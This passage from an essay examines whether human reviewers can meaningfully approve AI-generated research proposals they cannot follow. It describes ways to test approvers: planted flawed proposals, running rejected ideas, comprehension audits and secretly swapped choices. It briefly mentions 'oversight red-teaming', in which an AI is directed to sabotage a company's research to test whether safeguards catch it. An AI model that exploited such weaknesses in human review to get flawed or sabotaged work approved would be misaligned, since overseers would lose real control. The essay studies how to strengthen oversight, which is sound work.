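The case for human approval is much weaker when the choice is between two proteins and no reviewer can follow the AI's argument for one of them. The reviewers then disagree about what will work, and they can't settle that by deliberating because they don't understand the evidence. They can't provide an independent check either, since they can only trust the AI or refuse.

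Most real decisions mix the two. To choose between childhood and elderly leukaemia, the charity will want to know how likely each programme is to succeed. If only the AI can estimate this, its estimates may decide the matter even when people deliberate sincerely. Voters have a similar problem when they rely on economists' forecasts, but they can compare forecasters and vote again in a few years.

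Heidari and Mohseni could answer that the other half of their test rules out such cases, because it lets researchers adopt a method only when they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. This is consistent, but it means refusing many good proposals from an AI that, by assumption, is better at science than the reviewers. They accept some of this loss, and allow scientists to set understanding aside in emergencies if the stakes are exceptional, the decision is democratic and public, and the results get priority for later study. Even then, people must still choose the direction, which reviewers find hard when they can't follow the science.

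The labels don't help here because they apply to findings. An untested proposal is not yet verified, and this one isn't understood either. Reviewers may do best to approve a small trial for a reason they can honestly give, such as that it is cheap and safe and will produce a clear result by June. They would be endorsing the trial without claiming to understand the theory behind it.

### Planting bad proposals

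Under any of these arrangements, reviewers can start approving proposals without properly checking them. One way to test for this is to plant proposals known to be bad, such as an experiment on a cell line that other laboratories have reported as contaminated, and withdraw them before anyone carries them out. If a reviewer rejects the planted proposals no more often than ordinary ones, her review isn't filtering out those flaws.

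Anthropic's experiment ran this kind of test on commands. Late in a session, its testers refused about 5% of the time, close to the 3% rate at which ordinary users refuse ordinary requests. Journals have run such tests too. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. Nobody seems to have run the test on people who approve AI research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related idea, *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and checks whether anything catches it, but they note that this mainly tests automated safeguards.

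Planted proposals test only whether an approver catches flaws that somebody already knows about. They may also overstate how well she catches real flaws, because people miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An approver who sees a planted flaw every day will probably be more alert than one who meets a real flaw twice a year, which is a reason to keep planting flaws after the test is over.

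### Running what the approver refused

Planted flaws can't show whether an approver recognises promising work. To test that, the laboratory needs a blind comparison like the one suggested for the oncologists' drugs, which would include her choices, some random proposals and some that she rejected. If her choices do no better than the random ones, she is adding nothing. She might be careless, or it might have been impossible for anyone to tell the proposals apart in advance. Planted flaws would help to distinguish these two explanations.

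The test needs hundreds of proposals. With an r of 0.25, the five proposals she picks from thirty should beat random ones by about 0.36 standard deviations. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 120 chosen and 120 random proposals, even if the laboratory could measure quality perfectly. If its measurements correlate only 0.5 with true quality, it needs nearly 500 of each. A group that tests five drugs at a time would never test enough proposals, but an organisation whose agents run hundreds of small experiments a week could finish within a couple of months.

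The study by Si and colleagues is probably the closest anyone has come to testing reviewers of AI proposals by running the ideas they scored poorly as well as those they scored well. People carried out all 43 ideas, whatever their scores. In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation began funding some unconventional projects that a jury picked and others that it drew by lot from the remaining proposals of sufficient quality. That compares a jury's favourites with a lottery but leaves out the ideas the jury thought poor. No laboratory should run a proposal that an approver refused as dangerous, so this test can measure only how well she recognises promising work.

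### Asking for the reasons

The third requirement in Heidari and Mohseni's framework, real authority to reject, is easy to test by rejecting something. Stated reasons are harder to test because the AI has usually supplied some. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. The auditors choose the work and give short notice so that nobody has time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the team explains the design, decisions and results without using AI to produce answers. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until someone can.

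An approver who only rubber-stamped a proposal would be unable to explain what it assumes, why she preferred it to the alternatives, or what result would show that it was wrong. The auditors would also look for records from the time of the decision, since understanding acquired the night before the audit doesn't count. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet piloted the audits, which they call a meaningful limitation. They cite a randomised experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards. If AI help has the same effect on approvers, many would fail the audits.

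Some who passed might not deserve to, because people are good at explaining choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. For a few pairs, the researchers secretly handed people the photograph they had turned down and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons for the choice.

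An auditor could use the same trick by adding a proposal the director refused to the list of those she approved last month, then asking her why she approved it. Her other explanations deserve some trust if she objects that she never approved it, but probably not if she defends it fluently. The test would take an afternoon, but nobody appears to have tried it on people who approve research.
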